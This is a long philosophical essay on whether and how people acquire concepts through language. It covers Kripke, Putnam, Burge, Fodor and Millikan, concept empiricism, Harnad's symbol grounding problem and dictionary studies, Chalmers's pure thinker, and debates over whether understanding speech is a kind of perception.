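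Kripke objects that such descriptions are circular. The philosopher William Kneale thought that "Socrates" meant "the individual called 'Socrates'" because it is trifling to tell anyone that Socrates was called Socrates. Kripke answers that it is just as trifling to say that horses are called horses, and this does not show that "horse" means "thing called a horse". A speaker who decides to use "Glunk" for the man he calls "Glunk" has not picked out anybody.

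The circularity is a problem only if the description concerns the speaker's own use of the name. Kripke accepts that someone could decide to use "Socrates" for whoever the Greeks called by that name. But this cannot explain how the Greeks themselves referred to him. Such a description can also pick out the wrong person or nobody. Kripke notes, for example, that the prophet Isaiah would not have recognised the name "Isaiah".

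Another common objection is that molybdenum might have had a different name. If "molybdenum" meant "whatever people call molybdenum", it would be contradictory to suppose that people had never called molybdenum by that name. But as Kripke himself points out, a description can fix what a word refers to without giving its meaning. For example, people could once use a particular stick to fix the length of a metre, even though heat might have made that stick longer. Similarly, the reader could use the description to settle which metal she means and then imagine that metal with another name.

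Many people share the name John, so "whoever people call John" does not pick out one of them. The descriptionist may instead propose "whoever the person I got the name from was talking about". But speakers often forget or misremember where they heard a name, and Kripke holds that reference depends on the actual chain of speakers who passed the name along, not on what the speaker believes about it. A more careful descriptionist can describe the chain itself, so that the reader thinks of molybdenum as whatever lies at the origin of the use of the word that reached her. This description gives the word the same referent as Kripke's account wherever his chain is intact. But if the chain already connects her with molybdenum, it is unclear why she also needs to describe it.

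This view also has a problem with translation. It implies that a French reader of an article about *molybdène* has a thought about a French word, while her English counterpart has a thought about an English one. Yet they seem to believe the same thing when both believe that molybdenum is expensive.

### Experts as instruments

The philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed that he depended on botanists to tell elms from beeches, but he did not think this revealed anything about meaning. In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), he defended the view that a concept refers to whatever it is connected with in a reliable, lawlike way, however roundabout the connection. A chemist who uses litmus paper to make her thoughts about acids respond to acids doesn't borrow a concept from the paper. In the same way, a man who asks a botanist whether a tree is an elm is using the botanist to make his own thoughts about elms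 respond to elms. Fodor joked that this was the exploitation of experts, not a division of labour in semantics.

Fodor and Millikan, who compares a speaker to a camera or a microscope, both treat other people as means by which a thinker makes contact with things. Both also hold that the concept he ends up with is his own. But Fodor looks to how the thinker's thoughts would respond to elms, given the help available to him, whereas Millikan looks to the history and function of his concept. Fodor also denies that having one concept requires having any particular others, so his account has no role for templates.

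Fodor's comparison is weaker than it first appears. When the man asks, "Is this an elm?", the botanist's answer makes his thoughts track elms only because the botanist uses "elm" for elms. If the botanist used it for beeches, the man's thoughts would track beeches. Fodor can say that this is how the instrument works, but it still works through the public meaning of a word, which is what Putnam was trying to explain.

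### Millikan's disagreement

Millikan rejects the idea that hearers borrow concepts in her reply to commentators on the 1998 article. Two of them had associated her view with Kripke's chain. The psychologist Frank Keil had taken her to mean that people take out loans on concepts, knowing that experts can back them. She objects that both pictures imply that someone else "really" has the concept while the hearer does not. She also rejects the softer view that people who acquired a concept without relying on language, as Socrates's friends acquired their concept of Socrates, have it in a different way from other people.

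This follows from her view of concepts as abilities. A metallurgist recognises molybdenum much better than the newspaper reader does, but the reader is not using the metallurgist's ability. The metallurgist also learned much of what he knows from colleagues and textbooks, so it would be hard to divide owners sharply from borrowers even among experts.

Her other argument starts from the claim that children are born knowing nothing about how minds work or what happens inside people when they speak. A child can see things without knowing about light, and can likewise learn about things from speech without knowing about speakers' minds. So the child does not need to suppose that her mother has a concept, let alone that there are experts somewhere. Nor do the child's intentions settle what her concept is about. Millikan remarks that nobody thinks the function of vision depends on the intentions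 of people who have eyes, and she holds that the function of concepts does not depend on intentions either.

The argument from children is a serious problem for the description "whatever people call molybdenum", because nobody can think of molybdenum that way without some idea of people calling things by names. It has less force against the other theories. Putnam's ordinary speakers only have to live in a community that contains experts, and Burge's patient would have his concept even if he never deferred to one. Kripke does require an intention, but it may be a modest one. A two-year-old could have it without any theory of reference if she repeats "Grandpa" to go on talking about the man her mother is talking about.

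Millikan's complaint about who "really" has the concept is fair to Evans, who allows that a consumer may be unable to think about the person he names, but not to Burge, who holds that the patient believes he has arthritis in the same sense as the doctor does. Millikan herself needs some people to have had direct contact with a substance, if Papineau and Shea are right that a concept could not otherwise have the function of tracking it. But for her, these people explain how a name came to carry information about the substance, and others do not borrow the concept from them.

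Burge and Millikan disagree more clearly about mistakes. Burge would presumably say that the child who calls both lions and house cats "kitty" has the ordinary concept and a false belief about lions, provided she would accept correction. Millikan calls her concept equivocal, and being willing to accept correction does not separate the facts she has already stored together. By the same reasoning, the patient's concept of arthritis would be slightly equivocal if he had been adding to it what he learned from the ailment in his thigh.

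### When all the experts are dead

Silphium, a plant that the ancient Greeks and Romans used as a seasoning and a medicine, seems to have vanished in antiquity. Botanists disagree about which species it was, so there is no established expert who could identify it. Yet someone who reads about silphium in the Roman writer Pliny seems able to wonder what it tasted like.

Kripke's theory easily allows this, since a chain of speakers and writers connects the reader with the people who named the plant. On Evans's theory, only consumers are left. They can still refer to the plant that the producers knew, but they can't correct their mistakes by examining it. Putnam has more difficulty, because he says that people could hardly use a word like "elm" if nobody had a way of recognising elms. He mentions, but does not develop, the idea that speakers might divide the labour across time, which would let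 ancient cooks and doctors serve as the experts. If the reader's concept were a loan in Keil's sense, no experts would be left to supply the knowledge that the reader lacks.

Fodor's theory faces the most trouble, because the reader has no expert to use as an instrument. She could use the ancient descriptions and the pictures of the plant on the coins of Cyrene, but these may not be enough to distinguish silphium from its close relatives. If they aren't, Fodor may have to say that the reader's thoughts are not about silphium in particular. Millikan can say that they are, because silphium was the source of the information that Pliny passed on. The death of the experts has made it harder for the reader to learn more, but has not changed what her concept is of. In this case Millikan is closer to Kripke than to Fodor.

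Millikan may disagree with Kripke about names that no longer carry much information. According to Kripke, someone who knows only the story of the fish still refers to Jonah, because an unbroken chain of speakers connects their use of the name to him. Millikan could say that the name still has the function of helping people pass on information about the prophet. But hardly any of what has been passed down about him is true, so using the name to gather information about him is a poor example of the ability she describes. Her theory does not clearly settle whether this person has a concept of Jonah.

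### One word for two kinds

Jade is the opposite kind of case, because there were plenty of experts but they all took two minerals for one. Jadeite contains sodium and aluminium, while nephrite contains calcium, magnesium and iron. Nobody knew that they were different minerals until Alexis Damour analysed them in the nineteenth century. Putnam holds that the word "jade" applies to both. He adds that if Earth had contained plenty of both ordinary water and a different but superficially identical liquid, it would have been correct to say that there were two kinds of water. Burge would presumably agree about jade, since on his view a hearer acquires the concept that goes with accepted usage, and accepted usage covers both minerals.

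Kripke's answer depends on how the word "jade" began. Chinese carvers worked nephrite for thousands of years before large amounts of jadeite reached them from Burma in the eighteenth century. If the chain of speakers leads back only to nephrite, then people who call jadeite "jade" have been mistaken all along, which is hard to believe. Kripke could avoid this conclusion by allowing that people gave the name afresh to the new stone. Evans can say that carvers and dealers who handled both stones became producers for both. The Schroeters' answer depends on what makes best sense of the tradition. If people valued jade mainly for its look and feel, both minerals probably count.

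Millikan's theory implies otherwise. Before the discovery, a carver who learned how one piece of jadeite responded to his tools might expect the same of nephrite, which is tougher but slightly softer. His concept of jade was equivocal to the extent that he combined what he learned about the two minerals, even though he used the word as everyone around him did and would have deferred to any expert. A customer who knew about jade only from what the carver said would have been confused too. Millikan suggests that after such a discovery people may begin to use the old word only to classify. A modern jeweller, for example, can use "jade" to mean "jadeite or nephrite" while keeping separate what she knows about each mineral.

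Putnam and Millikan need not contradict each other here. Putnam explains why a customer who told her friends in 1800 that she had bought some jade was telling the truth, whichever mineral it was, and Millikan explains why what she learned from one piece might not hold for the next. Burge cannot separate the two questions so easily, because he thinks that the community's use of a word helps to determine the content of a person's thoughts. On his view, the customer shared a good concept that covered both minerals, whereas Millikan's view implies that she and everyone she could have asked were confused in the same way.

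## The view that concepts must start from perception

The customer who learned about jade from a carver depended on what he told her, but she had also seen and handled stones herself. Philosophers who think hearers borrow concepts explain what a hearer gets from other people, but say less about what she must already have perceived. Concept empiricists think her earlier perception matters a great deal, because they hold that people build their concepts, directly or indirectly, from what they have perceived.

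Thomas Aquinas held that everything in the intellect came through the senses, and David Hume thought that simple ideas derive from simple impressions. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, David Chalmers (2024) distinguishes a strong form of the view from a weak one. Strong concept empiricism is the view that sensory experience or sensory representation is part of every concept. Weak concept empiricism, which few people dispute, limits this claim to some concepts, such as red.

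### Concepts made from perceptual records

The American psychologist Lawrence Barsalou defended a strong form of this view in *Perceptual Symbol Systems* (1999). On his account, when someone looks at a car, she attends to parts of what she perceives, such as the wheels, and her brain keeps a partial record of its own activity. Over time, records of how cars look, how they sound and how it feels to drive one combine into what Barsalou calls a simulator. She thinks about cars by using the simulator to partly re-create the experience of perceiving one. Barsalou extends this account to abstract concepts such as truth. Someone who hears that there is a balloon above a cloud can simulate the scene and compare it with what she sees. He suggests that the concept of truth grows out of finding that the two match.

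In *Furnishing the Mind* (2002), the philosopher Jesse Prinz describes concepts as perceptual representations that a thinker can call up to stand in for a kind of thing. On his view, a concept refers to the kind of thing that reliably activates it, rather than to whatever resembles it. Something of that kind must also have led the thinker to form the concept. Like Millikan, then, Prinz thinks that what a concept refers to depends partly on its history.

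Some experiments support the idea that people use perceptual records when they think. In 2003 Diane Pecher, René Zeelenberg and Barsalou found that people confirmed that blenders are loud more quickly after judging another fact about sound, such as that leaves rustle, than after judging a fact about taste. This suggests that after the taste question people had to switch from one kind of sensory record to another. It does not show that they needed such records to think about blenders.

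Strong concept empiricism also allows words to be part of a concept. People hear and see words, so a remembered word is a perceptual record, and Prinz allows that such records can help a thinker keep track of things like democracy, which have no particular look. If a reader's concept of molybdenum consists of the word and a few memories of other metals, all its ingredients come from perception. It is less clear whether, on Prinz's account, the concept refers to molybdenum. That depends on whether the metal counts as activating her concept when its influence reaches her only through chemists and journalists.

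In *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) argue that empiricists still give language too small a role. Empiricists grant that people learn the chemical structure of water from words, but think the core of the concept comes from dealing with water. Lupyan and colleagues point to number words as a case where language contributes more. Few people could invent words for exact quantities, yet children readily learn them, and people who grow up without number words struggle to represent exact quantities even when everyone around them uses numbers. An empiricist can reply that these children had already seen many groups of objects, and that the words taught them a new way to sort what they saw. The example supports the limited claim that someone who already has concepts from perception can gain more through language, but not the general claim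 that a concept can be acquired through language alone.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad came to a similar view through a problem about artificial intelligence. In the 1980s, many researchers thought of the mind as a system that manipulates symbols by rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. The philosopher John Searle had objected that a man who knew no Chinese could follow such rules, and so answer questions in Chinese sensibly, without understanding a word. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the symbols in a machine could have a meaning of their own, unlike the words in a book, which have only the meaning that people give them. He called this the problem of grounding symbols, which means connecting them to what they stand for without relying only on other symbols.

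Harnad asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more words that the learner doesn't understand. If she already speaks English, the task is very hard but perhaps not hopeless, since people have deciphered ancient scripts by drawing on their own language and their knowledge of the world. But if Chinese is to be her first language and the dictionary is her only source of information, he thinks she can never find out what any of the words mean. The limited claim roughly describes the English speaker's position, and the general claim describes that of the learner who has only the dictionary.

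Harnad's solution is that some symbols must name kinds of thing that the system can recognise through its senses. To recognise horses, a system has to learn which features separate them from other things. Stored copies of the shapes that horses cast on the retina are not enough, because there are too many such shapes and they blend into the shapes of mules and donkeys. Once the system can recognise horses, the word "horse" is grounded, and the system can then acquire new concepts from descriptions. In Harnad's example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes learns that a zebra is a striped horse, and can then recognise a zebra the first time she sees one.

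Most empiricists can therefore accept that a person can learn some concepts through language alone, though they deny that she could learn all her concepts this way. Barsalou can say that people combine simulators to imagine things they have never perceived. Harnad and his colleagues note that an English speaker can learn the German word *Schadenfreude* from the definition "glee at another's misfortune".

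However, the zebra is an unusually easy case. The newspaper reader knows little more about molybdenum than that it is a metal, which is also true of zinc. If people can acquire a concept through words only by combining features that pick out the thing, she has no concept of molybdenum. An empiricist who finds this too harsh could add "that people call molybdenum" to her description, but that brings back the problems with such descriptions. Or he could agree with Millikan that the reader can keep track of molybdenum by its name, and insist only that she learned what metals are like from her senses. He would then disagree very little with Millikan about the limited claim.

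### How many words does a learner need to know first?

Harnad's group later worked out how many words someone would need to know to learn the rest from a dictionary. A dictionary of eight words shows how this works, assuming the learner already understands small grammatical words such as "not" and "that".

| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| quagga | zebra that is plain behind |
| zebra | striped horse |
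| horse | animal that neighs |
| neigh | what only a horse does |
| striped | not plain |
| plain | not striped |
| animal | creature |
| creature | animal |

A learner who knows none of these words can't get started. But if she has learned "horse", "striped" and "animal" in some other way, she can look up "zebra", "neigh", "plain" and "creature". Once she knows "zebra" and "plain", she can look up "quagga", the name of an extinct zebra with stripes only on the front of its body.

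She needed to know at least three words, one from each loop in the dictionary. "Horse" and "neigh" define each other, as do "striped" and "plain", and "animal" and "creature". Someone who knew "horse", "neigh", "striped", "plain" and "zebra" would start with more words, but could never learn from the dictionary what an animal is.

In *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), Blondin Massé, Chicoisne and colleagues proved that the same rule holds for any dictionary. A set of known words is enough to learn the rest if and only if it includes at least one word from every loop. In their example of fifteen words, a learner needs to know five. The smallest such set is very hard to find in a large dictionary, because the loops overlap and no known method is fast in every case. The search becomes easier after removing every word that appears in no definition, and repeating this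 until no such words are left. In the small dictionary above, this removes "quagga" and then "zebra". The researchers call what remains the kernel.

In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014) applied this method to four English dictionaries, using only the first meaning of each word.

| Dictionary | Words (first meanings) | Kernel | Smallest set found |
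|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

For the two larger dictionaries, the last column gives the best result found in several days of computing, which is close to the true minimum. In principle, someone who knew the right 373 words could learn the other 24,759 in the Cambridge dictionary from their definitions. Many different sets of 373 words would work equally well.

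If people learn the necessary words through their senses, one might expect those words to be learned early and to stand for concrete things. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues checked this against ratings of tens of thousands of words. Most of the kernel is a large core of words that all lead to one another through their definitions. People learn these core words earlier than other words and use them more often, though the differences are not large. But the core words are about as abstract as the words outside the kernel. The more concrete words are in the small groups that make up the rest of the kernel, and every smallest set includes words from both the core and these groups. So the evidence on age fits the empiricist's expectation better than the evidence on concreteness.

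The numbers also depend on simplifications. As *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions* (2025) points out, these studies assumed that every word in a definition has the first meaning the dictionary lists for it. They also ignored grammar and treated each definition as an unordered list of words. A dictionary definition is often only a rough guide. Harnad's example, that an apple is a round, red fruit, also fits a cherry.

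Even with perfect definitions, the results would not refute the general claim. They show that a learner must get some words by means other than definition, but the researchers simply assume that those means are the senses. Blondin Massé and colleagues allow that evolution may have supplied some of the categories. Paul Bloom, a commentator on Millikan's 1998 article, cites an experiment that suggests how much infants may know before they have words. Infants who see a doll go behind a screen, and then a hand add a second doll, are surprised if the screen drops to reveal one doll or three. Children also learn many words by hearing them used, without definitions, and Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues leave this out of their model. Millikan, who doubts that people pass on definitions when they teach words, could accept all their numbers.

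### Mushrooms and hearsay

Angelo Cangelosi and Domenico Parisi, who also commented on the 1998 article, studied concepts with simulated organisms that live among edible and poisonous mushrooms. A small neural network controls each organism. It takes in the position and features of the nearest mushroom and produces a movement. No two mushrooms are identical, but the edible ones all resemble one pattern and the poisonous ones another. Organisms gain energy from edible mushrooms and lose it from poisonous ones. Those with more energy have more offspring, which inherit their parent's network with a few random changes.

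At first the networks responded to mushrooms with scattered patterns of internal activity. After many generations, edible mushrooms produced patterns that were similar to one another and different from those for poisonous mushrooms. Cangelosi and Parisi suggest that these patterns can count as concepts. They then gave the organisms a label with each mushroom, one for edible and another for poisonous. This made the two groups of patterns more distinct, and the organisms foraged better. Eventually a label could produce the right pattern and behaviour even without a mushroom.

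That fits Millikan's idea that a word is one more sign of the thing it names. But these organisms had learned every label in the presence of mushrooms. Cangelosi and Parisi wrote that the next step was for a label to produce the right pattern in an organism that had encountered it only with other labels. They thought this would capture how children acquire concepts directly through language.

*The Adaptive Advantage of Symbolic Theft over Sensorimotor Toil* (2001) compared learning by trial and error, which Cangelosi and Harnad call toil, with learning from what others say, which they call theft. Each forager moved around a grid of 400 squares with 40 mushrooms. It had to eat mushrooms with spots and mark the location of those with dark stalks. If a mushroom had both, the forager had to eat it, mark its location and return to it later. It also had to learn to ignore three irrelevant features.

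All the foragers first learned by toil when to eat and when to mark, along with a call for each action. In half of the trials, they then learned when to return by toil as well, using the features of the mushrooms. In the other half, they learned this from calls alone, without perceiving the features. The best of these "thieves" returned correctly to an average of 54.7 mushrooms, compared with 44.1 for the best "toilers". When Cangelosi and Harnad put equal numbers of thieves and toilers into one population and let the most successful reproduce, only thieves were left after fewer than ten generations.

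The thieves probably did better because their task was easier. Every mushroom of a given kind came with the same calls, while its irrelevant features varied. The thieves also learned from correction, not simply from being told. The program compared what they did with the correct action and adjusted their networks, as it did for the toilers. Cangelosi and Harnad ask whether we can learn much about human language from results in a "3-bit toy world", and answer that we can find out only with larger models.

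Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad came closer to the missing step. Their networks first learned the names of simple categories directly from examples. They could then learn a more abstract distinction, such as that between symmetric and asymmetric things, from statements that combined those names. This is a simple model of how someone learns what a zebra is from a description, and it supports the limited claim. It is not evidence against the general claim, because every network began with some directly learned names. The networks were set up this way because Harnad thinks learning has to start with such names, so the simulations could not test whether he is right.

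### Thinkers without senses

Chalmers argues that thinking does not require the senses. He asks whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything and has no mental images. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined a similar case, a man created floating in the air with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that they cannot touch. Avicenna thought this man would still know that he existed. The man isn't quite a pure thinker, as Chalmers notes, because he could see if someone uncovered his eyes.

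Chalmers starts with a system that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and proves that there are infinitely many primes. Such a system seems conceivable, and Chalmers holds that whatever seems conceivable is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Strong concept empiricism would be such a reason, but he thinks the evidence is against it. Psychologists now mostly hold that people think partly with sensory representations and partly without them, and there is strong evidence that mathematical thought doesn't need them. Even if all human concepts were sensory, other thinkers' concepts might not be. Chalmers reports that Barsalou himself allows that this could be true of artificial systems.

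A critic could reply that we can just as easily conceive of a machine that prints correct proofs without thinking, and that Chalmers has simply described his system as one that thinks. Chalmers admits that his arguments are quick and far from conclusive. But they show that empiricists need more than facts about human beings to rule out the general claim for every possible thinker.

Chalmers thinks a pure thinker could have the concepts of logic and mathematics, as well as concepts of cause, law, truth and itself. It could suppose that something causes its thoughts, or that there are unknown quantities related by certain laws. It could not fully grasp redness or pain. It probably could not think of Barack Obama or water either, except under some general description, because nothing would connect it to them.

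Chalmers then imagines giving this being language, which it takes in directly as text, without seeing or hearing it. If it reads that Obama was president of the United States and comes from Hawaii, it can begin to think about him, much as people do with strangers they read about in newspapers. People's use of the name goes back to Obama himself, so the text provides the missing connection. The being still could not fully grasp redness. At best it would understand it partially, like someone who knows a great deal about colours but has never seen one, or roughly like a person born blind.

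This is close to the general claim but not the same. Chalmers's argument is about which concepts his imaginary being could have, not how it acquired them. The being gets its concept of Obama from text, but it already has concepts of number, cause and existence. If it had to learn these from text too, it would be much like Harnad's learner with only a Chinese dictionary. If they were built in, it could do without perception, but it would not have acquired all its concepts through language.

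### Speech as contact with the world

A follower of Millikan could object that a dictionary is a poor model of what a language learner hears. The definition of "rain" stays the same whatever the weather, but people mostly say "it's raining" only when it is raining. For Millikan, hearing them say so puts the listener in contact with the rain, just as hearing drops on the roof does.

Harnad could answer that a person who hears drops on the roof can go outside and get wet. Someone who had only received sentences could notice that "rain" often appears near "wet" and "umbrella", but she could check these words only against other words. For Harnad, knowing a category means being able to do the right thing with its members, and she could not do anything with rain.

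Harnad and Millikan mean partly different things by grounding. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes grounding through perception and action, through reliable information about the world, and through taking part in a community's practice of giving reasons. Harnad requires perception and action. Millikan's account of reference requires information from the thing and a concept whose function is to collect that information, which she holds can arrive in words. A learner with only speech might therefore meet Millikan's requirements for reference without meeting Harnad's requirement for grounding.

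Harnad has since applied his argument to language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. As *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes, he originally aimed it only at systems that manipulate symbols by rules, and in 1990 he hoped that neural networks would help to connect names with things. But he expected those networks to learn from sensory input. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a conversation with GPT-4, Harnad objects that GPT-4 has learned only from words. He argues that it can't recognise any of the things its words stand for, so it can't ground new words through definitions either, because a definition helps only a learner who already understands the words in it. Like a dictionary, GPT-4 can explain to a person what a zebra is without understanding the explanation. Harnad accepts that GPT-4 performs remarkably well, and suggests that regularities in very large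 amounts of language help to explain this. But he thinks that grounding would require a robot that could recognise and deal with the things it talks about.

By contrast, *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that patterns in how words occur together are enough to ground a model's outputs if the world caused those patterns in the right way, though it does not explain in detail what the right way is. *A Categorical Analysis* answers that language models avoid the grounding problem without solving it, because they rely on text written by people already in contact with the world.

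Harnad likewise calls GPT-4's words "parasitic" on the grounding of the people who wrote its training data. But the newspaper reader relies on chemists and journalists in the same way when she thinks about molybdenum. An empiricist who grants that she can think about it must explain why it matters that she has handled other things, such as pans and coins. Harnad answers that she learned what a metal is by handling them, so she can understand what she reads about molybdenum.

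## Whether understanding speech is a way of perceiving

The newspaper reader can apply what she knows about metals to molybdenum only if the printed word connects her to molybdenum. Millikan explains this connection by saying that people who understand speech perceive what the speech is about. Many philosophers agree that people learn about molybdenum from newspapers but reject that explanation.

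Millikan thinks that seeing and understanding speech both work by translation rather than reasoning, as Jacob explains in *Millikan's Teleosemantics and Communicative Agency* (2015). A viewer's brain translates patterns of light into representations of edges and angles, without the viewer drawing conclusions from premises about her retina. In conversation, the speaker translates a belief into a sentence, and the hearer translates the sentence back into a belief.

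### The laughing child and the patient

The philosopher Tamar Gendler objects that only agents with intentions produce speech, whereas light from a cat reaches the eye whether or not anyone intends it to. She thinks this explains why speech misleads people more often than sight does. A speaker's intentions also affect how we hear a sentence. "I am dying" sounds different coming from a laughing eight-year-old than from a tearful cancer patient. Gendler concludes that understanding a sentence involves interpreting the person who says it, so speech is not a direct medium.

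Millikan replies that oars look bent in water, though nobody is tempted to believe they are. Likewise, the child's words present someone as dying, and we don't believe them. But Gendler's point was that the two utterances present different appearances, not that we believe one and dismiss the other. She seems to be right, since few people who hear a laughing child shriek "I'm dying!" have even a passing impression that the child is dying.

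Millikan's remarks about context suggest a better answer. Someone who knows which house she is in can interpret the ambiguous hum without thinking about anybody's intentions, and a laugh could likewise belong to a pattern that hearers have learned to read. This answer is harder to believe when the speaker gives no outward clue. If a friend says flatly, "What a wonderful speech", a hearer may have to consider what the friend thinks of such speeches to tell whether the friend is joking.

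Gendler also suggests that sight may be more like speech than it seems, because what people see depends on the ideas they bring to it. Millikan largely accepts this. She denies that each sense has one basic layer that people perceive directly, with everything else left to inference, and she agrees that perception is fallible at every level. She insists only that the ideas a perceiver brings need not work like premises in an argument.

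### Which rain, and whose book

The psychologists Bradley Franks and Nick Braisby ask what connects a hearer's word with the right substance if she has never encountered it. If the answer is a chain of speakers who each intend to use the word as the previous speaker did, as in Kripke's theory, then a child who tracks things through words must notice when speakers' intentions change. Those intentions cannot be observed, so the comparison with perception fails. Franks and Braisby add that even pointing does not by itself show what someone is pointing at.

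Millikan replies that functions, not intentions, determine what a concept is about. This answers the question about reference, but it doesn't explain how a hearer finds out what a speaker is talking about on a given occasion.

Jacob presses this second question with examples taken partly from the philosopher François Recanati. Someone calling from Paris may say "It's raining" and mean that it is raining in Chicago. "Everyone is asleep" usually means everyone in one household. "John's book" could be the book that John wrote, bought, lost or dislikes. Jacob thinks that in such cases the hearer has to work out what the speaker has in mind.

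Millikan compares hearers to people who read animal tracks. Quail may leave the same tracks in one wood that pheasants leave in the next, so a hunter needs to know which wood she is in. She doesn't need to know anything about minds. Similarly, if two people on the telephone have been discussing a flood in Chicago and one says it is raining, the topic is enough to show the other where.

Other cases are less clear. Suppose John, a novelist, has lent a friend a cookery book, and she says she has left John's book on the train. Her husband might work out which book she means by remembering whether she was carrying John's novel or the cookery book. Or he might ask himself which of them she would describe as "John's book", and then he is thinking about her mind. People probably do both. This is compatible with Millikan's 1984 claim, which was only that understanding is direct perception "in the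 most usual cases", but it means that hearers sometimes have to reason about speakers.

### What a sentence leaves out

Niko Scharer, a philosopher who likes Millikan's theory, thinks that understanding speech may be even more like other kinds of perception than Millikan realises. A small child may treat "kitty" as just a sound that goes with cats. She probably hears it around cats more regularly than she hears purring, and adults usually say it when she is already looking at the cat. Dogs respond to commands in much the same way. Scharer thinks a young child expects things to have names just as she expects them to have colours and tastes.

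Millikan replies that the child perceives, in the first instance, the world rather than words or sounds. She adds that children learn most words by hearing them in whole sentences, not by having someone point things out. This second point matters more for her claim about concepts, because a child can learn from a sound that merely goes with cats that a cat is near, but not that African dormice come out only at night. Scharer's proposal may describe how children begin to use words, but not how they learn about things they have never met.

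The psychologist Frank Keil doubts that even whole sentences resemble perception. When dormice waddle on television, parts of the picture move as the dormice do, but nothing in the sentence "dormice waddle" corresponds to the waddling. Millikan replies that Wittgenstein thought language preserves structure and that modern theories of meaning assume it does, and she asks what Keil's argument is. She had already said in her original article that the correspondence is much more abstract than in a picture. Keil is right that the sentence doesn't show what the movement looks like, though it does show which animal does what.

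In *Hearing it rain*, Osorio-Kupferblum argues that the loss is greater than Millikan admits. Someone who hears her dog Fido barking may notice that he is hoarse and upset and has sneaked into the kitchen. If she is merely told that a dog is barking, she learns none of this. Millikan answers in her 2004 book that perception through language is just as direct and merely has less content. Osorio-Kupferblum replies that the access itself is different. Hearing Fido adds to the listener's stock of memories of barking, whereas understanding the sentence draws on memories she already has.

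This objection seriously challenges the claim that hearing a report is perceiving, but it is less damaging to the claim that people acquire concepts from reports. A reader who learns that African dormice are nocturnal draws on what she already knows about animals and the night, but she also gains a new fact about dormice. The objection would be much more serious if she had no such knowledge to draw on, so it bears mainly on the general claim.

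### Understanding without believing

Jacob mainly criticises Millikan for leaving the speaker's mind out of her account of understanding. He follows the British philosopher Paul Grice, who held that a hearer understands a speaker by recognising what she is trying to get across. In Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's version of this view, a woman who tells a man that the shop is shut intends to inform him of this, and also intends him to recognise that intention. He understands her once he recognises what she wants to tell him, whether or not he believes her.

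Sperber argues that people need to keep the two steps apart because speakers and hearers have different interests. If people believed everything they heard, liars could exploit them, and listening might stop being worthwhile. Sperber and his colleagues therefore think humans evolved ways of filtering what others tell them. A hearer may consider whether the speaker knows the subject and means well, or whether what she says fits what he already believes.

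According to Jacob, Millikan's books give a different account of conversation, in which the interests of speakers and hearers mostly coincide and people generally expect others to follow conventions without first working out what they believe and want. One of her examples is the flag on an American mailbox. A resident raises it after putting letters inside, and the mail carrier sees it and collects them. Millikan holds that believing what someone asserts is also a conventional response, and that people talk about beliefs and desires mostly to explain behaviour afterwards.

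Hearers often understand speech without believing it, even when nothing has gone wrong. A juror, for example, can understand a defendant's denial perfectly while reserving judgment. This is an objection to this picture, but Millikan can accommodate it. Jacob himself notes that a sentence can have the function of producing a true belief and fail to produce one. A wary traveller in a desert can also see what looks like water without believing that there is any, so the possibility of understanding without believing does not distinguish speech from sight.

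Filtering need not involve elaborate reasoning either. In a comment on Jacob's article, Marius Jung treats a hearer's assessment of a speaker as a kind of argument from probabilities. Jacob replies that a hearer can assess a speaker's competence or honesty without constructing an argument.

Jacob also points out that a request such as "Close the window" doesn't describe anything a hearer could perceive, and that nobody can perceive that there is no greatest whole number. These examples count against the claim that all understanding is perceiving, but they have little bearing on concepts of dormice or molybdenum, since Millikan told her commentators that her theory covers only concepts of substances.

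Both sides appeal to evidence about children. In one test, Sally puts a toy in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the experimenter asks where Sally will look for it. Most three-year-olds point to the box, as if Sally knew what they know. Millikan argues that since three-year-olds already speak quite well, understanding speech can't depend on having a concept of belief.

Jacob answers that children may fail the test because the question is hard for them, and that experiments without questions suggest much earlier understanding. In a 2011 study by Atsushi Senju and colleagues, some eighteen-month-olds tried on an opaque blindfold and others tried on a trick one that they could see through. The children then watched a puppet hide a toy in front of a woman and take it away while she was blindfolded. When she uncovered her eyes, only the children who had worn the opaque blindfold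 tended to look first at the toy's old hiding place, as if they expected her to search there.

Researchers have had difficulty reproducing some experiments of this type. In 2021 Dora Kampis and colleagues repeated a 2007 study of two-year-olds that Jacob cites, using two laboratories, and did not get the original result. Two members of the team had co-written the 2007 study. Even if infants understand false beliefs, it doesn't follow that they use this understanding when they hear a sentence.

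An experiment by György Gergely and colleagues (2002) is closer to communication. A woman made eye contact with fourteen-month-olds, spoke to them and then switched on a lamp with her forehead. When her hands were free, 69% of the children copied her, but only 21% did when her hands were holding a blanket around her shoulders. In later work, this difference disappeared when the woman did not first address the children. Jacob takes this as evidence that infants recognise when someone means to show them something. But he also reports the psychologist Gergely Csibra's suggestion that eye contact and a special tone of voice may simply signal this intention. If so, infants need very little inference to recognise it, which is closer to what Millikan would expect.

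Millikan also accepts that young children notice what speakers are trying to do and what they are looking at. But she denies that this requires a full theory of mind, since cats and dogs also recognise one another's goals. She and Jacob therefore disagree more about how much understanding of minds this requires than about what children notice.

### Distracted readers

Whether people can understand a statement before they believe it is partly an empirical question. Gilbert, whose work on distraction Millikan cites, traced two answers to Descartes and Spinoza. On Descartes's view, people first understand a statement and then accept or reject it. On Spinoza's view, they accept it as they understand it and can reject it only afterwards, which fits Millikan's comparison with sight.

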